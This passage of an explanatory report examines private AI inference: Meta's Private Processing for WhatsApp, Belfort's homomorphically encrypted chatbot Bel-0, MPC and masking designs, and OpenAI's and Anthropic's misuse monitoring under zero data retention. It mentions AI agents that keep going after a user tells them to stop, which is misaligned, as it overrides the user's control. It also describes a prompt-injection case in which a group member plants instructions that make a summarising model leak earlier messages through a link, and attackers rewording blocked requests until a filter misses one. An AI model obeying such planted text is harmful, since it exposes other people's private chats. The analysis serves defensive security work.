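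Private Processing also lacks fully reproducible builds. Meta gives eligible researchers the compiled software and has published some of the source code, but they can't rebuild the whole system and compare measurements, which they can do with Confer. Meta also keeps its models and their standing instructions private. The log contains their hashes, so Meta can't swap them unnoticed, but outsiders don't know what they are. NCC Group suggested depositing copies with a third party, who could examine them if a dispute arose.

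Cloudflare's log is weaker than the logs that browsers use for website certificates, whose entries form a tree of hashes that lets outsiders detect a missing or altered entry. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that Cloudflare's log has no such tree. Phones accept a measurement because Cloudflare has signed it, so users have to trust Cloudflare to publish everything it signs. Trail of Bits also raised this problem, and Meta promised a stronger design in future versions.

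A virtual machine image could also process messages for its entire life before any outsider sees it. Meta releases a new base image every week, and at the time of the audit each one expired after three weeks. If an image contains a security fix that a supplier wants to keep secret for now, Meta may withhold the image from researchers, typically for up to 90 days.

Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that users still have to trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to hide malicious behaviour in the unpublished parts, and not to conspire with Fastly or Cloudflare. Those two companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so their main incentive to stay honest is their reputation.

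WhatsApp users can switch on a report that records which messages the app sent to Private Processing, the responses it received, and the attestations of the machines involved. Few people will read the attestations, but a journalist who suspected an attack could ask an expert to check them.

### Confer's work with Meta

In March 2026, Marlinspike announced that he would help bring Confer's technology to Meta AI. A decade earlier, WhatsApp had adopted the encryption protocol he helped develop for Signal, which brought it to far more people than Signal reached. A similar step for AI would matter a great deal, because few people will switch to a small private chatbot with weaker models.

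Two months later, on 13 May, Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. PPC Land (2026) reports that its conversations disappear by default and that Meta promised that "no one - not even Meta" could read them. Meta planned to roll out Incognito Chat over the following months, followed by Side Chat, which lets a user privately ask Meta AI about an ongoing WhatsApp conversation.

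It is unclear how much of this, if any, is Confer's work. Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, which Meta designed before the partnership. The white paper's account of a request in October 2026 names AMD, NVIDIA, Fastly and Cloudflare as outside companies, but not Confer. If Meta adopts fully reproducible builds, that would be a plausible sign of Confer's influence, since Confer already has them and Meta was still working towards them at the time of the audits.

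Incognito Chat is also a separate mode that users must choose. Private Processing does not cover ordinary conversations with Meta AI, and Meta can read those. According to PPC Land's timeline, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising since December 2025. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) reports that a March 2026 change to WhatsApp's privacy policy in Ireland added troubleshooting and usage information to the data Meta receives from people who use the built-in chatbot.

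The two modes use the same assistant in the same app, but their privacy is very different. A user who asks about lithium in the ordinary chat because it was already open gets none of the protection described above. Meta's direction on privacy also varies across its apps. Instagram stopped supporting end-to-end encrypted chats after 8 May 2026, five days before Meta announced Incognito Chat.

### Whether a server can be an "end"

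Portnoy and Klosowski, who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in September 2026 that AI and secure messaging remain in conflict despite TEEs. They say people assume that the content at each end of a secure messenger is private to the participants. Encryption supports this mathematically until a message arrives, but can't control what happens on the recipient's phone. An AI feature that sends the message on to a company's server blurs the line between the private ends and everything outside them.

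Knodel and colleagues reached a more permissive view in 2024, with several conditions. They considered training shared models on encrypted messages incompatible with end-to-end encryption (E2EE). They said providers should process messages on the user's device whenever possible. If a server processes them instead, no third party should be able to see the content, and the server must use it only for that user's request. Providers shouldn't advertise E2EE without qualification if AI features send content to third parties by default, and the features should be off until users agree to them.

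Private Processing meets most of these conditions if it works as designed. It does worst on the preference for running the model on the user's device. The Llama model in the 2025 audit had eight billion parameters, which take up about four gigabytes at four bits each. Expensive phones could just about run it, but many WhatsApp users have cheap phones that couldn't, so Meta has a reasonable case for using servers. It could still have used them only where the phone was too weak.

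Meta's white paper is more careful than its advertising. It presents Private Processing as a way to raise privacy where E2EE "is not possible" and phones aren't powerful enough. The aim is the same level of privacy, but with different technology and guarantees. Yet the paper also describes data as "encrypted end-to-end" between the user's device and the application in the TEE.

That second description is defensible. The IETF draft by Knodel, Celi and colleagues defines an end as a system that sends or receives messages. A TEE that receives a request, answers it and alone holds the server's keys fits this definition, at least if the phone has verified it. Besides, WhatsApp's existing encryption also depends on hardware and on Meta. NCC Group notes that the app's source code isn't public and that users must trust Meta's process for building it.

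The EFF's side can reasonably answer that a phone belongs to one of the participants, while the TEE is in a building owned by the company that encryption was supposed to exclude. Each virtual machine also serves many people, so someone who breaks into one can read strangers' requests, whereas a stolen phone exposes its owner's chats. Finally, people who write in a group expect their messages to reach the recipients' phones, but not Meta's server.

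The TEE's effect on privacy depends on what it replaces. Incognito Chat replaces an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can read everything, and the user is the only person in the conversation. Calling it private is therefore fair, and whether to call it E2EE is mostly a question of terminology. Summarising a chat, by contrast, lets a machine read messages that previously only the participants' phones could read. Even if that machine is very well protected, this makes the messages somewhat less safe, so WhatsApp shouldn't describe a summarised chat as having the same E2EE as other chats.

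### The other people in the conversation

In the family group, only the person who taps the button has to agree to the summary, even though relatives' names and messages go to the server.

WhatsApp's answer is Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that blocks AI features in a particular chat, but someone has to know about it and turn it on. Knodel and colleagues wanted AI features to be off until users opt in, and noted that group consent makes this difficult. Summaries work the opposite way for the other members of a chat, whose messages are available to the AI unless someone objects.

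Meta's defenders can point out that encryption has never stopped recipients from sharing messages. Anyone in the group could already show the chat to a friend or paste it into ChatGPT, which would be much worse for the others' privacy, and a private summary may even reduce such copying. But pasting 60 messages into another app takes some effort and feels like passing them on, while a summary button makes passing them on routine.

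Group members can be attackers as well as victims. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a person who joins a group late and can't see its earlier messages. This person posts a message instructing the model to put a link in the summary, with parts of the conversation hidden in the web address. If another member taps the link, the newcomer receives those parts. NCC Group rated the risk low because the whole group would see the instructions, and it marked the flaw as fixed. It also suggested that the app could remove senders' identities before sending the messages, which would make it harder to tell who wrote what if the messages leaked.

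## Bel-0, a chatbot that computes on encrypted prompts

Bel-0 is a chatbot whose server can answer a prompt without decrypting it. The Belgian company Belfort, a spin-off of KU Leuven's cryptography group COSIC, released it as a research preview on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

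Confer, Apple and Meta decrypt prompts inside protected hardware, so their users depend on that hardware. FHE removes this dependence. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, says that unless somebody breaks the cryptography, the computer doing the work gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. Computing on encrypted prompts makes Bel-0 about 70 times slower than an ordinary chatbot. The public preview also lacks the protection that FHE can give, because all its users share one secret key.

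### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Bel-0 uses an encryption scheme called CKKS, after the initials of its four inventors. CKKS works on decimal numbers and gives slightly inexact results, which suits language models because they tolerate small rounding errors. The toy version below has a single number as its secret key and would be easy to break, but its algebra closely resembles that of CKKS.

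All arithmetic in the toy version keeps only the last six digits of a result. The secret key is *s* = 1,234. To encrypt the number 2.5, the user's device does the following:

1. It multiplies 2.5 by 100 to get a whole number, 250.
2. It adds a small random error, here 1, to get 251. This error is called noise.
3. It picks a random number *a* = 567,890 and computes *a* × *s*. The last six digits are 776,260.
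4. It adds the 251 to get *b* = 776,511. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*).

To decrypt, the device computes *b* − *a* × *s* = 251 and divides by 100 to get 2.51, close to the original 2.5.

Suppose the device also encrypts 1.2, with a noise of 1 and the random number 314,159. This gives the pair (314,159, 672,327). A server without the key can't read either number, but it can add the two ciphertexts part by part to get (882,049, 448,838). When the user decrypts this pair, the result is 372, or 3.72. The correct sum is 3.7, and the extra 0.02 is the sum of the two errors.

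The noise makes the scheme secure. Without it, anybody who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could solve equations such as *b* = *a* × *s* + 250 for *s*. A real key consists of thousands of small numbers instead of one. A computer can easily solve thousands of exact equations, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them when each contains a small unknown error. Cryptographers call this a lattice problem.

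Multiplication is harder. Decrypting two ciphertexts and multiplying the results would give

(*b*₁ − *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ − *a*₂*s*) = *b*₁*b*₂ − (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*s* + *a*₁*a*₂*s*²

The server can compute *b*₁*b*₂, the bracket and *a*₁*a*₂ from the ciphertexts alone. But the new ciphertext has three parts instead of two, and it would keep growing with further multiplications. The user therefore gives the server an evaluation key, which contains *s*² in encrypted form and lets the server shrink the ciphertext back to two parts without learning *s*.

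### Why the multiplications run out

In the toy example, the product of the two hidden numbers is 251 × 121 = 30,371. Both factors were scaled up by 100, so the product is 10,000 times too large and stands for 3.0371. To restore the usual scale, the server divides the ciphertext by 100. The hidden number becomes about 304, but the range for hidden numbers also shrinks, from 1,000,000 to 10,000. The result of another multiplication, such as 304 × 304 = 92,416, would not fit in that range.

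Real ciphertexts start with a far larger range, but each multiplication still uses up part of it. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, describe this as a budget of levels, with each multiplication using one. The total used depends on how many multiplications happen in sequence. A thousand multiplications done side by side use one level, while multiplying a number ten times in a row uses ten.

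A language model needs far more levels than a ciphertext has. Bootstrapping lets the server refresh an exhausted ciphertext by itself. The server could instead send the ciphertext back to the user's device, which would decrypt and re-encrypt it, but the device would have to do this many times for every token.

In CKKS, the server first treats the exhausted ciphertext as if it had the large range again. Decryption used to ignore multiples of 10,000, and now it doesn't, so the hidden number may have become 70,304 instead of 304. The server has to remove the 70,000 without seeing it. It does this by computing a formula that approximates a wave repeating every 10,000, so that 304, 10,304 and 70,304 all give roughly the same result. The formula itself takes many multiplications, so the large range must be big enough to leave some levels over. (Bootstrapping restores room for multiplication. It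 doesn't remove the errors that have already built up.)

Lim and colleagues say bootstrapping is extremely compute-intensive and often the main bottleneck. Each token in Bel-0 passes through 32 model layers, and according to Belfort's *Current limitations*, every layer needs its own bootstraps.

### What a language model needs besides multiplication

Before encryption, software has to turn the prompt into tokens and each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Lim and colleagues note that research on encrypted models generally assumes the user's device does this. One CKKS ciphertext can hold thousands of these numbers. The server can add two encrypted lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list so that every number moves by one or more places.

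This is enough for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Take a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the encrypted list (5, 6). The server multiplies the list by the matrix's diagonal, (2, 4), and gets (10, 24). It then rotates the list to (6, 5), multiplies it by the remaining entries, (1, 3), and gets (6, 15). Adding the two results gives the correct product, (16, 39). The server has the model's weights in readable form, so only the user's side of the calculation is encrypted, and multiplying by a matrix of any size uses one level.

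Large matrices need many rotations, though. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) identifies these rotations as a major source of overhead in fitting transformers, the type of network behind most language models, into packed ciphertexts. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, also takes more computation than an ordinary matrix product because both factors come from the prompt and are encrypted.

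The harder operations are those that can't be written exactly with additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into weights that add up to 1:

softmax(*x*ᵢ) = e^*x*ᵢ / (e^*x*₁ + … + e^*x*ₙ)

The server has to approximate both the exponential and the division. A textbook formula for e^*x* is 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6. At *x* = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the true value of 2.72, but at *x* = −5 it gives −12.3 instead of 0.0067. The formula (1 + *x*/256)²⁵⁶ is more accurate at *x* = −5, where it gives 0.0064. The server can compute the 256th power by squaring eight times, but that uses eight levels.

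Division has a similar problem. To find 1/*d*, the server can start with a guess *g* and repeatedly replace it with *g*(2 − *dg*). If *d* is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24 and 0.2496, which approach the correct answer of 0.25. If *d* is 20, the same first guess leads to −0.4 and then −4, and the guesses keep getting worse. An ordinary program could use the value of *d* to choose a better first guess, but here *d* is encrypted, so the program's designers have to know beforehand how large it can become.

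Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a steady size, raises the same difficulty because it requires dividing by a square root. Longer formulas work over wider ranges but use more levels and require more bootstrapping.

### Choosing a token without seeing it

At the end of each step, Llama 3.1 scores each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The simplest way to choose the next token is to take the one with the highest score. This is easy when the scores are unencrypted, but the server can't see which of two encrypted scores is larger.

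Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that Bel-0 makes its choice from the scores under encryption, so the user's device needn't take part in every step. Bel-0 could instead send all the scores to the device and let it choose.

Older methods run a tournament in which half the tokens drop out each round. For 128,000 tokens this takes 17 rounds, and every round needs a long formula that imitates a comparison. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, propose a method called CutMax that makes no comparisons. Its effect is easy to see with four scores, 1, 3, 3 and 9:

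1. Subtract the average, 4, which leaves −3, −1, −1 and 5.
2. Divide by the standard deviation, 3, and add 1. The results are 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67.
3. Raise each result to the third power, which gives 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 19.

The highest score's share of the total has risen from 56% to 97%. Avitan and colleagues use higher powers and find that three or four rounds are enough for a large vocabulary. At the end, the server has an encrypted list with nearly 1 at the chosen token and nearly 0 everywhere else. In their tests on realistic model outputs, CutMax was 24 to 35 times faster than earlier methods.

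The server can multiply this list by the table of embeddings to get the chosen token's embedding, still encrypted, and feed it back into the model. It can also vary the answers, as ordinary chatbots do, by adding suitable random numbers to the scores before finding the highest. Knowing those numbers doesn't reveal which token was chosen, because the scores stay encrypted.

Despite Bel-0's many approximations, encryption reduces the quality of its answers only slightly. Faisal reports a test with 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens in which Bel-0 chose a different token from ordinary Llama in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 times. If such differences are spread evenly, about 8% of 300-token answers contain at least one. A different token is often just as good.

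But that only makes Bel-0 as good as a small model from 2024. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) reports that WIRED's reporter got wrong answers from it, including some about restaurants in a Brooklyn neighbourhood.

### Three minutes for a 300-token answer

De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, the company's announcement, gives a wait of up to five seconds for the first token and a speed of about two tokens per second after that. The more exact figures are 4.8 seconds and 1.7 tokens per second. An answer of 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, therefore takes

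4.8 + 299 / 1.7 ≈ 181 seconds

The answer takes three minutes and occupies all eight GPUs for a single user, so it uses about 24 GPU-minutes. With the rounded figures from the announcement, it would take 155 seconds and 21 GPU-minutes. An ordinary model would finish in two or three seconds.

The cost is less clear. According to 4Nieuws, WIRED puts Bel-0 at more than 600 times the cost of an ordinary language model. Faisal repeats this figure but supports it with 2,800 tokens per dollar for Bel-0 and 5.6 million for the same model without encryption, which is a 2,000-fold difference. The 2,800 is Belfort's estimate for several users sharing one B200, but the preview currently serves one request at a time. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for a B200, the 300-token answer would cost about $1.60, which is fewer than 200 tokens per dollar.

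*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) estimates that cryptographic methods make computation 100 to 10,000 times more expensive, too much for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. Bel-0's cost is consistent with that estimate, and its speed is somewhat better than the estimate implies.

Bel-0 is still a large improvement on earlier systems. In 2025, the research system *EncryptedLLM* used GPUs to run one step of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, over 200 times faster than on ordinary processors. Sylph, the best academic prototype in Faisal's account, produces 0.083 tokens per second and would need an hour for the 300-token answer. Proton justified Lumo's design partly with experiments in which an encrypted reply took more than a day. That argument needs updating now that a reply takes three minutes, although few people would wait that long for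 each one.

Belfort recommends Bel-0 for work that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight. But the preview limits prompts to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the prompt and answer together to 513 tokens, so a user can't submit even one full page to be summarised. Classifying short records is more realistic, since the preview could sort about 4,000 in eight hours if each label took five tokens.

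Bel-0 has a length limit because the server has to keep an encrypted record of all the tokens so far in GPU memory, and the current software stores this record in a fixed number of ciphertexts. This limit also prevents Bel-0 from answering follow-up questions. Lumo and Confer resend the earlier turns of a chat with each new message, but a few turns would exceed Bel-0's limit.

Belfort plans to serve several users at once in 2027. It also plans two larger models, Bel-1 with 27 billion parameters and Bel-2 with 70 billion. Faisal reports that Bel-1 will have fewer but wider layers. This makes sense because wider layers mainly add work that can run in parallel, while each additional layer adds sequential multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping. By 2029, Belfort hopes to use its own chips to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. This target is ambitious because the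 preview's current costs are far above it.

### One key for everybody

Two privacy claims about Bel-0 are not true of its public preview. Belfort promises on the preview's start page that "only you can read the answer", and De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key. On the same page, Belfort invites visitors to "Ask anything. Even what you’d never tell the cloud." and suggests sensitive questions about lab results and clients' portfolios.

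Belfort lists among the preview's limitations that all users share one secret key. The company has also published the seed, the starting value from which anyone can regenerate that key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it. According to 4Nieuws, WIRED reported that Belfort kept the shared key on its own server. This makes little difference in the preview, since the key isn't secret, but in a real service it would let the company read the conversations.

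The start page clearly warns people not to submit real sensitive data, and the announcement clearly recommends using only test data. The suggested questions fit poorly with these warnings. A visitor who asks about ibuprofen and lithium, relying on the page's claim that nobody else can read the question, has misunderstood the preview, partly because of the page itself.

Belfort says that sharing one key keeps the preview simple, because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for every secret key. WIRED gives another reason, which is that generating keys took an hour in its test and would put off most visitors.

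The demo still shows that the server doesn't need the secret key to compute an answer, so the same software would work if the user alone held the key. Belfort says testers have already used Bel-0 with their own keys. The shared key is therefore a shortcut in the demo rather than a flaw in the method, but people who try the public version don't get the advertised privacy.

### What individual keys would require

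With individual keys, the user's device would generate a secret key and keep it. It would also generate the evaluation keys, which contain encrypted information about the secret key, and upload them once. The evaluation keys are so large because the server needs separate ones for different rotations, as well as for multiplication and bootstrapping.

Uploading 45 gigabytes takes about five hours on a home connection that sends 20 megabits per second, and six minutes at one gigabit per second. For a million users, the server would have to store 45 petabytes. GPU memory may be a tighter limit than storage. A B200 has room for about four sets of evaluation keys and nothing else, so serving many people on the same GPUs would require moving keys in and out of memory or spreading them across machines.

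Belfort puts the traffic after the upload at about 1.4 megabytes for a question and a 100-token answer, which is less than the size of many web pages.

These numbers suit a hospital or a bank better than an individual with a phone. Belfort says that future releases will give a key to each user or organisation. An organisation could generate its keys on a server, upload them over a fast connection and share the secret key among its staff, but any employee with the key could then decrypt colleagues' prompts.

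The table compares the preview with the planned design. It assumes that each person has an individual key in the planned design.

| Adversary | Public preview | Individual keys |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Ciphertext, because of TLS | Ciphertext |
| Insider at Belfort or its cloud provider | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Operator that alters the server's software | Readable | Ciphertext, but the answer may be false |
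| Operator that alters the user's software | Readable | Readable |
| Court or government | Readable, if Belfort records the ciphertexts | Ciphertext, unless Belfort has to alter the user's software |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Maker of the server's chips | Readable, if a flaw exposes the ciphertexts | Ciphertext |
| Another customer on the same hardware | Readable, if they can copy ciphertexts | Ciphertext |

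### What FHE does not protect

Users still have to trust the software on their own device, because it handles the prompt before encryption and holds the secret key. Like Confer's web version, Bel-0 runs in a browser, so its server could send altered code to one person.

FHE also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model. Belfort acknowledges that the server could run a different one and return its answer as a valid ciphertext, even without being able to read the question. As Belfort points out, ordinary AI services offer no such proof either, but Confer and Apple use remote attestation to provide evidence of which software is answering. An operator could combine the two methods by running FHE inside an attested machine. If someone then compromised the hardware, the user would lose the assurance about the model but the prompt would stay private.

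The server can see each request's arrival time, network address and size. It may also learn the length of the answer. The token that marks the end of an answer is encrypted like every other token, so either the user's device signals the server to stop, or the server always continues to the limit and wastes most of the work when the answer is short. A relay like Apple's could hide the network address, but the server could still use the evaluation keys to link requests from the same user, because each user's ciphertexts work only with that user's keys.

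Belfort calls Bel-0 the world's first end-to-end encrypted language model. For confidentiality, the planned design fits the term better than any TEE service does. The user's device is at both ends and the server handles only ciphertext, as it does with Lumo's stored chats, so there is no dispute about whether a server counts as an endpoint.

However, the IETF draft by Knodel, Celi and colleagues also requires integrity and forward secrecy. FHE inherently lacks integrity because it is designed to let the server change the ciphertext. Forward secrecy would require replacing the secret key often and deleting the old one, which is hardly practical when each new key takes an hour to make and requires a 45-gigabyte upload. Someone who steals a user's key in 2030 could decrypt every prompt the server had recorded under it. Confer avoids this problem by making new session keys for each connection.

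### The lattice results of November 2026

On the day Belfort released Bel-0, the AI developer Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, including a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a regular structure. The algorithm is relevant to FHE because CKKS also depends on structured lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or the signature standard ML-DSA.

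A finding about those standards doesn't necessarily apply to CKKS, which uses different parameters. Belfort's list of limitations doesn't cover the results. Faisal reports that Bel-0 has a stated security level of 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, but the discovery of a faster attack would lower this figure.

If lattice cryptography weakens, Bel-0 would need a new way to compute on encrypted data, but practical FHE schemes generally depend on lattices. A TEE service can switch to a different key exchange because its model works on readable text.

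### Splitting the prompt between computers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides a prompt by dividing the work among several parties, none of which can read the prompt alone. Suppose two servers keep only the last two digits of every number. The user splits the number 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, and sends one part to each server. To multiply the hidden number by 3, the first server computes 186 and keeps 86, and the second computes 135 and keeps 35. The user adds 86 and 35 to get 121 and keeps the last two digits, 21. Each part looks random alone, so neither server learns the 7.

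The arithmetic requires much less computation than FHE as long as one factor is public. The parties have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or compute a softmax, and a language model performs these operations many times per token. Lim and colleagues therefore name communication as the main obstacle. In many designs, the user's device is one of the parties, so it has to stay online and do part of the computation.

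If two servers share the work instead, privacy depends on their not combining their parts of the prompt. Apple's users make a similar assumption about the relay companies, but cooperation would be worse here because two MPC servers could read a prompt by adding their parts together, while Apple and a relay company would still need a compromised node.

### Sending disguised numbers to an ordinary GPU

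Some hybrid designs use a TEE on the main processor and let an unprotected GPU do the heavy arithmetic on disguised numbers. They were a response to the slowness of TEEs that had no GPU. Slalom, an early system of this kind, works as follows for a hidden number *x* and a weight *W*:

1. The TEE picks a random mask *r* and computes *Wr* in advance.
2. It sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *r*), which equals *Wx* + *Wr*.
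4. The TEE subtracts *Wr* and has the correct result, *Wx*.

If the mask is completely random and the TEE uses it only once, the GPU receives no information about *x*. Slalom can also check the GPU's work with a random test that is much faster than repeating the multiplication. But perfect masking works on whole numbers within a fixed range, so the TEE must round the model's decimals, which makes the answers less accurate.

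*SpliTEE* keeps the decimals and adds noise according to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from noisy data. More noise gives more privacy but causes rounding errors. For example, a computer that stores eight digits rounds 0.1234567 + 1,000,000 to 1,000,000.1, so subtracting the million leaves 0.1. The paper calculates how much noise the system can add before such errors affect the answers.

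In tests on two models, with three and four billion parameters, *SpliTEE* was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an Intel TDX virtual machine without a GPU, and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. The paper also reports that an attacker who saw the unmasked numbers could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy, while one who saw them with noise added did little better than guessing words that are common in any prompt.

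Other designs disguise part of the data by shuffling it. Shuffling doesn't change the numbers themselves, so if the model is open-weight, an attacker can recover the prompt without trying the enormous number of possible orders for a list of 4,096 numbers. The attacker computes the list that each possible first token would produce, sorts each list and the shuffled one from smallest to largest, and finds the match. The attacker then repeats this for each later token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million attempts, which is feasible on ordinary hardware.

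TwinShield, a hybrid system for transformers, combines shuffling with multiplication by a secret number for the operations that simple masks can't handle. *SpliTEE* criticises this combination as improvised and open to algebraic attacks, and notes that TwinShield's designers offered no proof of security. This objection is serious because close analysis can break a disguise that only looks random.

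*SpliTEE* assumes that the GPU's owner is curious but follows the instructions, and its TEE still handles the prompt in readable form. Anyone who breaks the TEE can read everything, so hybrids, unlike FHE, still depend on secure hardware. Confidential GPUs have also made hybrids much less necessary, since a well-tuned service now loses only a few percent of its speed when it runs on them. Hybrids remain useful mainly for operators with older or cheaper GPUs that have no confidential mode.

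## OpenAI and Anthropic, which combine private processing with misuse monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor how people use their models. They look for users who are planning cyberattacks, for example, and can suspend their accounts. A company that can't read chats can't review them for such misuse. In August and September 2026, both companies announced systems in which software examines business customers' chats without showing them to the company's staff. In November, OpenAI also began testing Private Inference, a separate service that runs models in TEEs.

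None of this covers personal ChatGPT accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the data settings for OpenAI's consumer plans stay the same. Someone who uses a personal account to ask ChatGPT about ibuprofen and lithium still sends OpenAI a readable question.

The business systems build on zero data retention (ZDR), an operator's commitment not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days when a company's software uses its models, but approved customers can have their content excluded. ZDR covers storage, so the server still reads each prompt to answer it, as Proton's does for Lumo. It also has small exceptions. For example, the model's working memory of a prompt may stay encrypted on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

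### Misuse spread over many requests

Under ZDR, OpenAI's software can check each request as it arrives, but has no record of earlier requests to compare it with. In an example that The Next Web quotes, each request looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest a cyberattack.

Suppose one customer in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and attackers are ten times as likely as other customers to ask how to find servers running a certain program. That request raises the odds of an attack to about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify suspending the customer. Five equally suspicious, independent requests raise the odds to about even, but a system that judges each request alone would still put them at about 1 in 10,000 each time.

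Attackers can also reword a blocked request until one version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. The failed attempts are a clear warning, but only if someone is counting them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds two cases: people who coordinate across several accounts, and AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

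Someone therefore has to keep the earlier requests, and Anthropic's first solution was to do so itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI presented its own system as a way to avoid this.

### Private Safety Processing

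OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026 and promised a rollout and a technical white paper for September. By November, its developer documentation listed PSP among the options for approved customers. It works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's model answers it.
2. A copy of the exchange goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also announced a version with storage on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
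3. An automated system reads related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse.
4. If it finds one, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose which chats to show OpenAI.

"Zero data retention" in this system means zero retention by OpenAI. A customer that previously kept no logs now has to keep some.

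Appeals matter because most alerts about rare events are false. Suppose 10 million groups of related requests include 100 real cases of misuse. A detector that catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else produces 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would normally read the flagged chats to find the 90 real cases, but with PSP they depend on the customer to explain what happened.

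That should work well when a hospital finds that one employee has misused its account, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the customer can refuse to share its chats or share only harmless ones. OpenAI must then either suspend a customer without seeing evidence or keep serving a possible attacker. An attacker might also delete incriminating records from its own storage before the software reads them, unless the system detects gaps.

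OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Its documentation describes two replacements, Private Retention and Safety Retention:

| Arrangement | Where the chats are | Who can review them |
|---|---|---|
| Default terms | OpenAI's servers, for up to 30 days | Software and OpenAI's staff |
| ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Software |
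| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Software, and staff if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, if software flags them | Software and OpenAI's staff |

A hospital that chose OpenAI for its ZDR could therefore find that a new model is available to it only with retention.

OpenAI scans every image or file that customers submit for child sexual abuse material. If the software flags a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for staff to review, even under ZDR. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse images they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for them. OpenAI therefore already has a way to send customer content flagged by software to a human reviewer, and policy, more than technology, limits it to one kind of content.

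### What a customer-held key protects

OpenAI says that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI's computers can use them. An older OpenAI product, Enterprise Key Management, is separate from PSP but shows how much can depend on this. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* and OpenAI's overview of the product describe two layers of keys:

1. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the customer's data with it.
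2. The customer's key management service, a program in the customer's own cloud account, encrypts the data key with a master key.
3. OpenAI stores the encrypted data alongside the encrypted data key.
4. When OpenAI needs the data, it asks the customer's service to decrypt the data key, then uses that key to decrypt the data.

The customer controls the master key, which never leaves the customer's account, but has given OpenAI permission to use it. Until the customer withdraws that permission, OpenAI's servers can read the data whenever the key service grants their request. The arrangement does protect the data from a thief who copies OpenAI's disks.

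PSP could work in the same way, with internal rules that keep staff away from the servers that decrypt the content. The monitoring software could instead run in the customer's own cloud account, or in a TEE that gets the key only after attestation. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't specify which. All three would fit its claim that staff can't see the content, but the first would depend mostly on OpenAI's internal controls.

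The legal exception for Private Retention suggests that OpenAI has some way to decrypt the logs, with or without the customer's help, since staff could not review them otherwise.

### Private Inference

PSP governs the stored copy of a chat and who may read it, whereas Private Inference is meant to protect the prompt while the model processes it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the product combines confidential computing with verifiable controls, is in alpha and has no published price.

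*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the models run in attested environments that even OpenAI's engineers should be unable to inspect. OpenAI is adding capacity but has given no date for general release. It seems to have wider plans, since its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* mentions private inference for ChatGPT, and the team's work extends to future consumer devices.

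The protection the alpha offers depends on whether the customer's own software checks the attestation and whether outsiders can rebuild the measured program, as they can with Confer.

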